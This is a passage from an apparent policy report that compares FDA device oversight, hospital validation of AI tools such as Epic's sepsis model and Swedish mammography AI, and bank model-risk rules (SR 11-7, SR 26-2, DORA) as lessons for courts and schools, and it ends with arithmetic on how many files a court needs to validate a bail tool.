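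A doctor may use a cleared device in ways the FDA didn't clear, because the FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. If the FDA cleared a scan reader for adults and a doctor uses it on a child, the doctor and the hospital are responsible for the result.

Manufacturers of AI devices often want to change them after clearance, and a significant change normally needs a new application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the risks each could bring. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. A change outside the plan can still require a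 new application.

A vendor of bail software could make the same kind of promise. Suppose its plan allowed a new model only if it gave the wrong conviction in at most 6 of 300 test files. The vendor could not ship an update that gave the wrong conviction in 11, even if it got more files right overall. The vendor would have to choose the pass mark before it saw the results. Someone would also have to read the plan and check that the vendor kept to it, and courts have no equivalent of the FDA to do this. A state court system could write the plan into its contract.

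### What the FDA does not review

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps doctors make decisions from the definition of a device, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains how the agency reads the exemption. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

- it doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart trace;
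- it works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines;
- it gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgment;
- it lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Software that gives one definite answer instead of a list of options fails the third condition. But the FDA now says it won't enforce its device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The table gives some of the FDA's examples.

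| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure from published guidelines and shows how the patient matches them | Not a device |
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Summarizes a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
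| Analyzes the scan itself | Device |
| Gives treatment recommendations directly to patients | Device, though the FDA doesn't enforce its rules against some low-risk products |

The fourth condition would be the most useful one for courts to copy. The FDA doesn't accept a professional's review as a safeguard when the decision is urgent, because people under time pressure rely more on the software's suggestions. By that standard, a bail summary that a judge reads during a five-minute hearing would need outside review before any court could use it. But the FDA considers the manufacturer's intended use, not conditions on the ward, so if the manufacturer expects doctors to have time to read the sources, the software can be exempt even in a hospital where they don't.

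None of the four conditions depends on how capable the software is. A highly capable language model that suggests treatments and cites its sources could be exempt, while a simple program that measures a lump on a scan is a device.

### What hospitals must do

The main federal rule on hospitals' use of these tools, section 92.210 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, concerns discrimination. It covers health programs that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. According to the text in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, a hospital must not discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such tools. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify which tools use those characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The rule was still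 in the official code in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024).

The rule applies to any automated or non-automated tool that supports a clinical decision, according to the law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, so it covers a paper checklist that adds points for a patient's race. A similar definition for courts would cover both COMPAS and a score that a clerk calculates by hand.

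The duty is otherwise fairly light. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote in a letter to health providers that the rule doesn't prescribe which steps they must take, and McDermott notes that it doesn't say how often they must check a tool. A hospital also has no specific duty to examine a tool that leaves out race but uses postal codes, which can reveal much the same thing, although the general ban on discrimination still applies. The rule doesn't require accuracy either, so a hospital could comply while using a tool that missed two-thirds of cases in every group of patients.

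Software for scheduling, billing codes and staffing falls outside the rule, and the FDA doesn't review it. But a program that predicts who will miss an appointment and double-books those patients can make some groups wait longer than others.

Guidance from the profession is broader. In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025), a nonprofit organization that accredits hospitals, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems, technology companies and patient groups. They expected the work to reach more than 80 percent of US health care organizations. They released joint guidance on September 17, according to the law firm Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. The guidance, which is voluntary, covers governance, privacy, data security, the reporting of safety events, and the assessment of risk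 and bias, according to Yoo, Ratican and colleagues in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

In 2026 CHAI published detailed playbooks to accompany the guidance, and the Joint Commission launched a certification for hospitals, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The playbooks cover topics such as oversight committees, impact assessments and vendor supervision. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the certification doesn't evaluate any AI product or use. A certified hospital has shown that it has a sound process for choosing and monitoring its tools, but one of those tools could still be poor.

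Medicine thus places its strictest duties on manufacturers. OMB's memo M-25-21 requires federal agencies, including Veterans Affairs hospitals, to test high-impact AI tools before using them, but no general federal rule seems to require the same of private hospitals.

### A sepsis model that hospitals adopted first

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis tool by the time Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor use the tool as an example of poor validation.

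A retrospective study compared the scores the tool had given patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals with what later happened to them. It covered 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The tool produced a new score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

The tool raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent. Only 843 of the alerts, about one in eight, were for patients who had sepsis. To measure what the tool added to doctors' own judgment, the researchers counted the patients with sepsis it identified who had not received antibiotics in time, and found only 183. When one stay with sepsis was compared with one without, the tool gave the higher score to the stay with sepsis 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent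 for chance.

Epic had reported much better results. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers consider imprecise. A buyer who read Epic's figure without asking how Epic defined sepsis would have expected too much of the tool. A court could make the same mistake with a bail tool if the vendor counted only missed court dates as failures and the court also cared about new crimes.

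Epic released a new version in 2022 that dealt with several of the criticisms and let hospitals adjust the model to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version did better than the old one at all four. On the same test, which pairs a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, it ranked the patient with sepsis higher 82 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the site.

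The differences between sites are the strongest evidence in this case for local validation. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set its alerts at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could use 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Even at the right setting, only 13 percent of the patients flagged at Michigan and 26 percent at Oregon Health & Science University developed sepsis. Michigan also had no reliable score before sepsis began for about 30 percent of its cases, because the tool needs a blood test that often wasn't ready in the first hour.

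All four systems had adjusted the model before using it, so the study can't show how it performs without adjustment. The study also didn't measure whether the tool saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version, though a better one was available, and nothing required them to switch.

### How many hospitals test their tools

In January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues published one of the first national studies of hospitals' own testing of predictive models in *Health Affairs*, based on a 2023 survey that 2,425 acute-care hospitals answered. About 65 percent of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 percent had tested them for bias (summarized in McDill 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*).

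A federal follow-up, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), suggests that these figures describe hospitals that test all or most of their models. Other hospitals test only a few. The table shows the follow-up's results for hospitals that use predictive AI.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
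| Test at least some for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Test all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Test at least some for bias | 73% | 74% |

Hospitals that already tested some of their tools seem to be testing more of them, while the share of hospitals that test none has hardly changed. The figures may overstate how much hospitals test, since the chief information officer usually answers the survey and nobody checks the answers. Only 51 percent of hospitals replied in 2024. A hospital can also say it tested a model for accuracy whether it used 50 patients or 50,000.

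The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that Nong's team found more testing at hospitals that built their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to a larger system. In the 2024 figures, small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals tested less. These hospitals mostly buy finished products, which developers may have designed for very different patients.

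Nong's team suggested several reasons why hospitals don't test, including cost, a lack of skills, and a belief that nobody requires it. That belief is largely correct for accuracy testing.

Hospitals have since adopted generative AI quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77 percent of 2,203 hospitals used it in 2025, up from 32 percent a year earlier. The most common use, at 73 percent, was software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. The study doesn't report how many hospitals tested these tools. Critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly remote and among the least equipped to test AI, were less likely than others to use predictive AI, but about as likely to use generative AI after allowing for other differences.

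### A mammography trial before wide use

Swedish researchers took the opposite approach with software for breast cancer screening. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

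The researchers had planned three analyses in advance and published them one at a time. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the first was a safety check covering 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with double reading, which was enough to show that the software wasn't causing them to miss more cancers. If it had been, the researchers could have stopped the trial.

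With more women included, the difference grew to 6.4 against 5.0 cancers found per 1,000 women, and radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports. Finding more cancers at screening doesn't help much if they would never have caused trouble, so the final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026, also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed. The AI group had 12 percent fewer of these. This could have been chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was no worse than double reading, and it did.

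Few institutions have evidence this good about any tool, but it applies to version 1.7 of the software in one country's screening program. The study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for version 1.7. Under the Swedish procedure, the score also determines which women have their mammograms read by a second radiologist, so a software update changes how the clinic works.

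British screening services had a similar experience with Google's mammography software, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Researchers first tested it on 115,973 old mammograms, then ran it live at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The live images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram. A court that tested a bail tool only on old files could miss a similar change, for example if the police had since redesigned their report form.

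### What a court or school lacks

Medicine has four things that help a hospital use AI safely, and a court or school mostly has to manage without them.

The most obvious difference between medicine and the courts or schools is that medicine has a product approval step. A 25-bed hospital can buy an AI scan reader that the FDA has cleared without repeating the FDA's review. No agency reviews a bail tool or an AI tutor before a US court or school buys it. A state could set up a smaller version of the FDA's review for the few products that most of its courts use.

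Courts and schools also have no strong tradition of clinical trials, though they could run some. A court could show judges the tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases and compare the results. A school could give an AI tutor to half its classes. The Swedish trial suggests how to do this safely, with an early check for harm and a rule for when to stop.

Doctors and nurses can lose their licenses, and patients can sue them for careless treatment, whether they followed a tool or ignored it. Judges are usually trained lawyers, but defendants generally can't sue them over a ruling. The clerk who checks a bail summary needs no license. Teachers need one, but their training rarely covers how to read a validation study.

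The largest gap between medicine and other fields is in whether institutions can observe outcomes. A hospital learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, and within two years or so whether a screened woman had cancer. A court never learns whether the people it detained would have returned to court, so a tool that detained far too many people could look excellent. Schools can measure outcomes more easily than courts, because they can give the same exam to students with and without an AI tutor.

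### Chatbots with no stated medical use

The FDA's system depends on manufacturers saying what their products are for. A general-purpose chatbot can answer almost any medical question, but its developer can say it isn't for medical use.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their health records and ask about test results. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard, notes that OpenAI says the product isn't a diagnostic tool, and argues that this isn't enough to take it outside device law. FDA guidance treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, and OpenAI is at least testing that rule with ChatGPT Health.

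*The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, supports the agency's limited regulation. Its example is Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for $4. The FDA hadn't moved to stop the company, largely because the agency doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. Cheap refills could help people who can't easily see a doctor, some of whom would otherwise go without medicine. But a system that decides whether to renew a prescription is doing part of a doctor's job without the license that would normally make someone accountable for mistakes.

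The same problem occurs inside hospitals. In the 2025 survey, 32 percent of hospitals offered patients a chatbot and 54 percent used AI to support clinical decisions. If a doctor types a patient's symptoms into a general chatbot, the manufacturer has not stated a medical use for the FDA to review, and the hospital may not know the doctor did so. The hospital is then in much the same position as the New Jersey court whose intern used ChatGPT.

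The FDA has begun to deal with products that do state a medical use. In July 2026 it cleared the first device with a language model that talks to patients, made by UpDoc, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. On August 18 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. It had not previously set out a comprehensive approach to them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

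The FDA paper suggests grading each function on two scales, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). One scale is how independently the software acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision, and the other is how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. The manufacturer would need more evidence as either rose. This resembles an authority trigger combined with a use trigger, and it would place the duty on the manufacturer.

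The FDA also suggests testing these products somewhat as medical schools test doctors. The manufacturer would run the software through benchmarks and then confirm its performance with clinical evidence. The comparison suits general-purpose models, because a medical license also covers many tasks that nobody listed in advance. But hospitals have senior colleagues watch a newly licensed doctor's work for years, and a doctor doesn't change overnight, as a model can when its supplier releases a new version.

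The comment period on the paper closed on October 19. The paper isn't guidance and changes no policy, and the FDA hasn't said whether its current legal powers would allow the approach.

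## How finance makes banks answer for the models they use

US bank regulators expect a bank to test its credit models itself, and they send examiners to check whether it has. They don't approve a model before the bank uses it, the way the FDA does with software that reads scans. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out these expectations in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known at the Fed as SR 11-7. In April 2026 they replaced it with looser guidance that leaves out generative AI.

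### What SR 11-7 expected

SR 11-7 defines a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is the potential for harm when people rely on an incorrect model or use a sound one for the wrong purpose.

Each bank was to keep an inventory of the models it was using, building or had recently retired. The inventory would list each model's purpose, the limits on its use, the people responsible for it and the dates of its tests. People who had neither built nor used the model would validate it before its first use, and the bank would review it at least once a year.

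The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the number of loans has the wrong incentive, and one whom the head of lending can ignore has no influence. The regulators didn't trust a model's users to find its faults, because users rarely complain about errors in their favor.

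A bank that bought a model had the same duty. It was to get test results and a statement of the model's limits from the vendor, then check the model against its own customers' records. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could still change the inputs and see how the output changed, or compare the results with another model's. The bank also needed a plan in case the vendor went out of business. Such a plan would have helped Los Angeles schools when their vendor AllHere collapsed.

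### One credit model from proposal to withdrawal

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets wants to buy a model that scores applicants for car loans. The car loan department proposes the model and becomes its "owner", accountable for how it performs. The department records the model's purpose, which is to estimate the chance that an applicant will default within two years. The bank then lists the model in its inventory as not yet approved.

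Validators from another department run the model on 20,000 old loans. It predicts 600 defaults overall, close to the actual 620. But among the 2,000 borrowers with seasonal jobs, it predicts only 60 defaults, half the actual 120. The vendor had built the model mostly on data from people with steady pay.

SR 11-7 allows a bank to use a flawed model under tight limits while it fixes the problem. For example, the bank's risk staff might approve a lending model only for applicants with steady pay and have a loan officer assess seasonal workers.

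Once the model is in use, the bank counts how often loan officers overrule it and tracks how those loans turn out. If the overruled cases do better than the model predicted, the model probably needs work. Two-year default rates take two years to measure, so the bank also watches early signs such as missed first payments. When the vendor ships a new version, the bank compares both versions' forecasts with what borrowers did, and switches only if the new one is more accurate.

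In the third year several local factories close, and defaults reach 5 percent, above the bank's limit of 4 percent. On 10,000 loans that means 500 defaults instead of the expected 300. At a loss of $8,000 each, the extra 200 cost the bank $1.6 million. The risk staff suspend the model, the department goes back to its old scorecard, and the inventory lists the model as retired.

This process has the same gap as bail decisions. The bank sees whether its borrowers repay, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have. It could find out by lending to a random sample of those applicants, at a cost it can estimate in advance.

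### The 2026 revision and generative AI

On April 17, 2026, the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
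|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, with lighter steps for small ones | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Complex methods only, excluding simple arithmetic, fixed rules, and generative and agentic AI |
| Review | At least once a year | As often as the model's use and risk call for |
| Validators | People who neither built nor use the model | Experts independent enough to be objective, however the bank organizes them |
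| Force | Regulators described "supervisory expectations" | Regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from it |

SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge and the duty to validate models bought from vendors. But it defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. When a model wrongly refuses someone a car loan, most of the harm falls on the applicant. Fair lending law bans discrimination and makes banks give reasons for a refusal, but a model can be wrong about someone without discriminating. If a court copied this definition, it would leave out nearly all the harm a bail tool can do, because that harm falls on the defendant.

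The agencies left out generative AI and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because both are new and changing fast. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage these tools under their general duties, and that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. Stanley (2026) likewise argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to deal with the risks. Even so, the agencies' 12-page document covers a model that scores car loans but mentions generative AI only in a footnote, even though a chatbot could read the same applications and recommend whom to refuse.

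The OCC filled part of this gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for examiners. The OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. It suggests that banks could apply stricter controls as the consequences of failure grow. They could classify a tool by those consequences, by how much the bank lets it do and by how closely people watch it, instead of by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Robodebt would also count as a simple but risky program. The OCC has therefore chosen something like an authority trigger over a capability trigger, though the framework sets no requirements for banks (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

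### What gives the duty force

A bank can't adopt a policy and then ignore it as easily as a school district can, because federal law requires regulators to examine most banks on site every 12 to 18 months, and the largest banks have examiners assigned to them all year. An examiner can pick the car loan model from the inventory, read the validation report, and ask the validator what happened to the warning about seasonal workers.

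The findings are confidential, so a bank can admit a weakness without frightening its depositors. If it doesn't fix the weakness, regulators can move on to public orders, fines, higher capital requirements and limits on growth. In the worst case a bank can lose its charter or its deposit insurance.

Part of the enforcement happens inside the bank. Under SR 11-7, validators had explicit authority to challenge the people who built and used a model, and risk staff could restrict its use. Internal auditors then checked the validators' work and reported to the board.

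Regulators have weakened the outside pressure on banks. A rule that the OCC and FDIC issued in August 2026 limits when examiners may make a formal finding, called a "matter requiring attention". The OCC's *Revised Policies and Procedures Manuals for Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) allows one only for breaches of banking law and for imprudent practices that have caused or could cause material financial harm to the bank, or that threaten the deposit insurance fund with a material loss. For lesser problems, examiners can offer a "supervisory observation", but they may not ask the bank for a plan or track whether it responds.

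A loss of $1.6 million would be small for a bank with $50 billion, so an examiner who found that nobody had validated the car loan model might only be able to issue an observation. Regulators reason that examiners should concentrate on problems that could make a bank fail, not on paperwork. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent limits of this kind, warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

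### How well it has worked

Examiners' findings are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many bad models examiners have caught. The public evidence comes mostly from failures, which may make the system look worse than it is.

In January 2012, less than a year after SR 11-7, a trading unit at JPMorgan exceeded its risk limit and then switched to a new model that roughly halved its measured risk. The bank's reviewers had approved the model. JPMorgan's internal investigation later found that staff ran it by hand through spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. It also found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure from the unit. The unit's trades lost about $6 billion. The reviewers lacked the influence that effective challenge requires.

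The 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank shows the limits of examiners. The Fed's review reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. When one of its models showed that rising interest rates could hurt it badly, the bank changed the model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which lowered the measured risk without changing the real risk. The examiners had identified many of the bank's problems but were too slow to force it to fix them.

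Both banks changed a model that produced an unwelcome result. A court that promised to suspend its bail tool at a certain error rate could similarly avoid suspending it by changing what counts as an error, unless someone else controlled the definition.

### Supervising the suppliers

A bank can test its own use of a model, but it can't inspect Amazon's data centers, and a failure there would affect thousands of financial firms at once. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, therefore puts the most important technology suppliers under direct supervision.

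Under DORA, each financial firm keeps a register of its technology contracts. The three EU agencies for banking, insurance and markets use these registers to identify the suppliers the industry depends on most. In November 2025 they named 19 "critical" suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Each supplier has one of the three agencies as its "Lead Overseer", as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains.

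The overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can fine it daily for up to six months, at up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover. A supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why, but national regulators can then, as a last resort, order banks to stop using that supplier. The strongest threat to a supplier is therefore losing its customers. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control this gives European regulators over US cloud companies.

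The banks keep their own duties throughout. They have reason to welcome the help because suppliers and other third parties caused a third of technology failures in the first annual DORA report, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

DORA uses another trigger, the number of firms that depend on a supplier, and it could soon cover AI developers. Officials at a Paris conference on December 2, 2026, indicated that specialist AI companies could come under direct supervision as banks rely on them more, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

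### The response to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Fed Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest US banks to an urgent private meeting on April 7, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted to be sure the banks knew of the danger and were protecting their systems.

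Regulators put pressure on the banks because of what an outsider might do with a more capable model, even though the banks had not deployed anything new. Developers had a part too, since Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and let some large US banks use it early for defense. Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) reports that by May those banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had found. Bloomberg Government's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that an industry group convened by the Bank of England had declared British finance "prepared" on April 22, which is not very reassuring given what the US banks found.

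Eurozone banks had no access to Mythos, but Frank Elderson, a senior supervisor at the European Central Bank (ECB), told them that this was no excuse for inaction. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), a letter the ECB sent on July 7 to the 110 banks it supervises directly, gave them until October 31 to submit a plan with named responsibilities, resources and dates. They had to patch software faster, improve their monitoring, check their suppliers and fix weaknesses that supervisors had already found, some of them in a 2024 stress test. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February.

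The three EU agencies followed on July 31 with *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), which gives banks examples of defenses without adding requirements. The agencies had also begun asking the critical suppliers how they were managing the new risks, and planned to cover the subject in their 2027 examinations. Banks can't fix flaws in other companies' software, and in December *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to act on slow patching by big technology companies.

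Here, more capable AI did lead to stricter demands on institutions, within about three months. Officials made these demands using their judgment under DORA, which sets no capability threshold. The ECB already had a team assigned to each bank, and these teams could read the plans and follow up on them. A county court also holds records that criminals want, but it generally has no supervisor who could set it such a deadline.

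### What public bodies could copy

A court, school district or benefits agency could adopt much of SR 11-7 without any new law. It could keep an inventory of its tools, record what each one is for, how often staff override its output and how those cases turn out, and stay able to work without the tool. None of this takes much technical skill. A court that listed a tool's purpose as "summarizes files" would at least have to change the entry before judges began using the tool for bail recommendations.

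Independent validation is harder. A county with one part-time technology officer can't pay a second person to challenge the first one's work. A state court system could employ a small team to validate tools for every county, as long as the team could suspend a tool and didn't answer to the officials who bought it.

Public bodies have no ready equivalent of the outside pressure that banks face. Someone would have to give examiners the power to open files and interview staff. Confidential findings would also suit courts less well than banks. Publishing a bank's weaknesses might start a run on its deposits, but a defendant has a strong claim to know that examiners found errors in the tool a judge relied on. Capital requirements don't carry over at all, because a court has no shareholders to lose money and a state can't close the only court in a county.

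The DORA model may be the easiest part for a state to build, because it involves few companies. If 400 courts registered the products they used, the state could see which two or three vendors most of them relied on and inspect those vendors itself. It would need a law authorizing the inspections and staff who understood the products. Like European regulators, it could at most threaten to tell customers to stop buying from a vendor.

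## Who can measure what a tool can do

A large bank employs validators to test its models, and examiners check the validators' work. A county court that buys a bail tool usually has neither, but someone still has to find out what the tool can do and how often it is wrong. The vendor, the court, a group of courts, a national testing body or a private assessor could each do part of this.

### General capability and local performance

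Testers need to measure a model's general capability only once. If the model behind the bail tool can break into a database, it can do so in every county, so one competent team can test for this on behalf of all of them. Most courts couldn't run such a test, and 400 courts repeating it would learn nothing new.

A tool's performance varies from court to court. One county's police type their reports while another's scan handwritten forms, and a tool may read the typed ones much better. Hospitals found similar variation with the newer sepsis model, which needed very different alert settings in Michigan and Georgia. Measuring local performance takes less technical skill, because a clerk who can read a criminal record can check a summary of one, but it requires the court's own files.

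Capability tests are meant to find a model's best performance, but someone measuring reliability should use the tool as a hurried clerk would. A court will probably be disappointed if the vendor advertises the result its engineers got with carefully tuned prompts. But if a regulator relies on the clerk's result to decide whether a tool is capable enough to need safeguards, the safeguards may be too weak.

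| Assessor | Access | Skill | Independence | Cost to the court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The whole product, but rarely the court's files | Knows the product well | Wants to sell the tool | Included in the price |
| The court | Its own files and outcomes, but only the product's inputs and outputs | Can mark summaries but not probe a model | May not want to find that it bought badly | Staff time for every test |
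| A pool of courts | Files or results from many courts | Can afford a few specialists | Good, if the testers don't answer to the buyers | A share of the total |
| National body | Models before release, if developers agree | High | Depends on the government of the day | Nothing |
| Private assessor | Whatever the contract allows | Varies | Depends on who pays and who chooses | A fee, or a higher price for the tool |

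### How many files a court needs

Suppose the court runs 300 randomly chosen past files through the tool, and its clerks find no mistakes in the summaries. The tool may still make mistakes on other files. If it made mistakes on 1 percent of files, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The chance would be even smaller at a higher error rate, so the court can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent.

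More generally, if n files are checked and none has an error, the error rate p is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies the rule to a court with 5,000 hearings a year, assuming a clerk needs 20 minutes to check every statement in a summary against the file.

| Files with no errors | Error rate is below about | Wrong summaries a year at that rate | Hours of checking |
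|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 500 | 10 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 1,000 |

Each extra digit of certainty takes ten times as much work. At $30 an hour, testing 300 files costs $3,000 and testing 3,000 costs $30,000. If a new model came out every two months, testing 3,000 files each time would take 6,000 hours a year, or three clerks working full time.

A rule that allowed no errors in 300 files would also reject many good tools. A tool that is wrong once in 200 files is better than the 1 percent standard, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 files without an error. If the clerks find one error in 300, the court can claim only that the error rate is below about 1.6 percent, and with three errors the limit rises to 2.6 percent. A vendor whose tool failed might ask to try again with another 300 files until it passed, so the court should fix the number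 of files and the pass mark in advance and count every attempt.

The sample shrinks when the court looks at particular groups. If a tenth of defendants need an interpreter, a test on 300 files includes about 30 of theirs. If the tool makes no errors on those 30, the court can conclude only that the tool's error rate for this group is below 10 percent. To reach the 1 percent standard for this group, the court would need 300 of their files, more than half of those it sees in a year.

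The arithmetic also holds only if the clerks mark the files correctly. If they misread one file in a hundred, a test on 3,000 files will show about 30 errors even if the tool makes none. Having two clerks mark each file and a third settle disagreements would correct most of the clerks' mistakes but roughly double the cost.

### Sharing the work

If 400 courts each tested 300 files, they would spend 40,000 hours on every new model, about what 20 people work in a year. If each court instead tested 30 files and sent only the scores to a shared office, it would spend 10 hours, or $300. The office would have 12,000 results, enough to put the average error rate below 0.025 percent if there were no errors, and no confidential file would leave a courthouse. The courts would first have to agree on what counts as an error, since clerks might disagree about something like a misspelled street name.

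A low average error rate can hide high error rates in a few places. Suppose the tool is wrong on one file in 1,000 in 390 of the courts, but on one file in 10 in the other ten, which use old scanned forms. The office would expect about 42 errors in 12,000 files, a rate of 0.35 percent, which looks fairly good. But about 30 of those errors would come from the ten courts with scanned forms, so the office would notice the problem if it recorded where each error came from. Each of those ten courts, checking only its own 30 files, would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one error. Thirty files are too few to show that a tool is good, but they are usually enough to show that it handles local paperwork badly.

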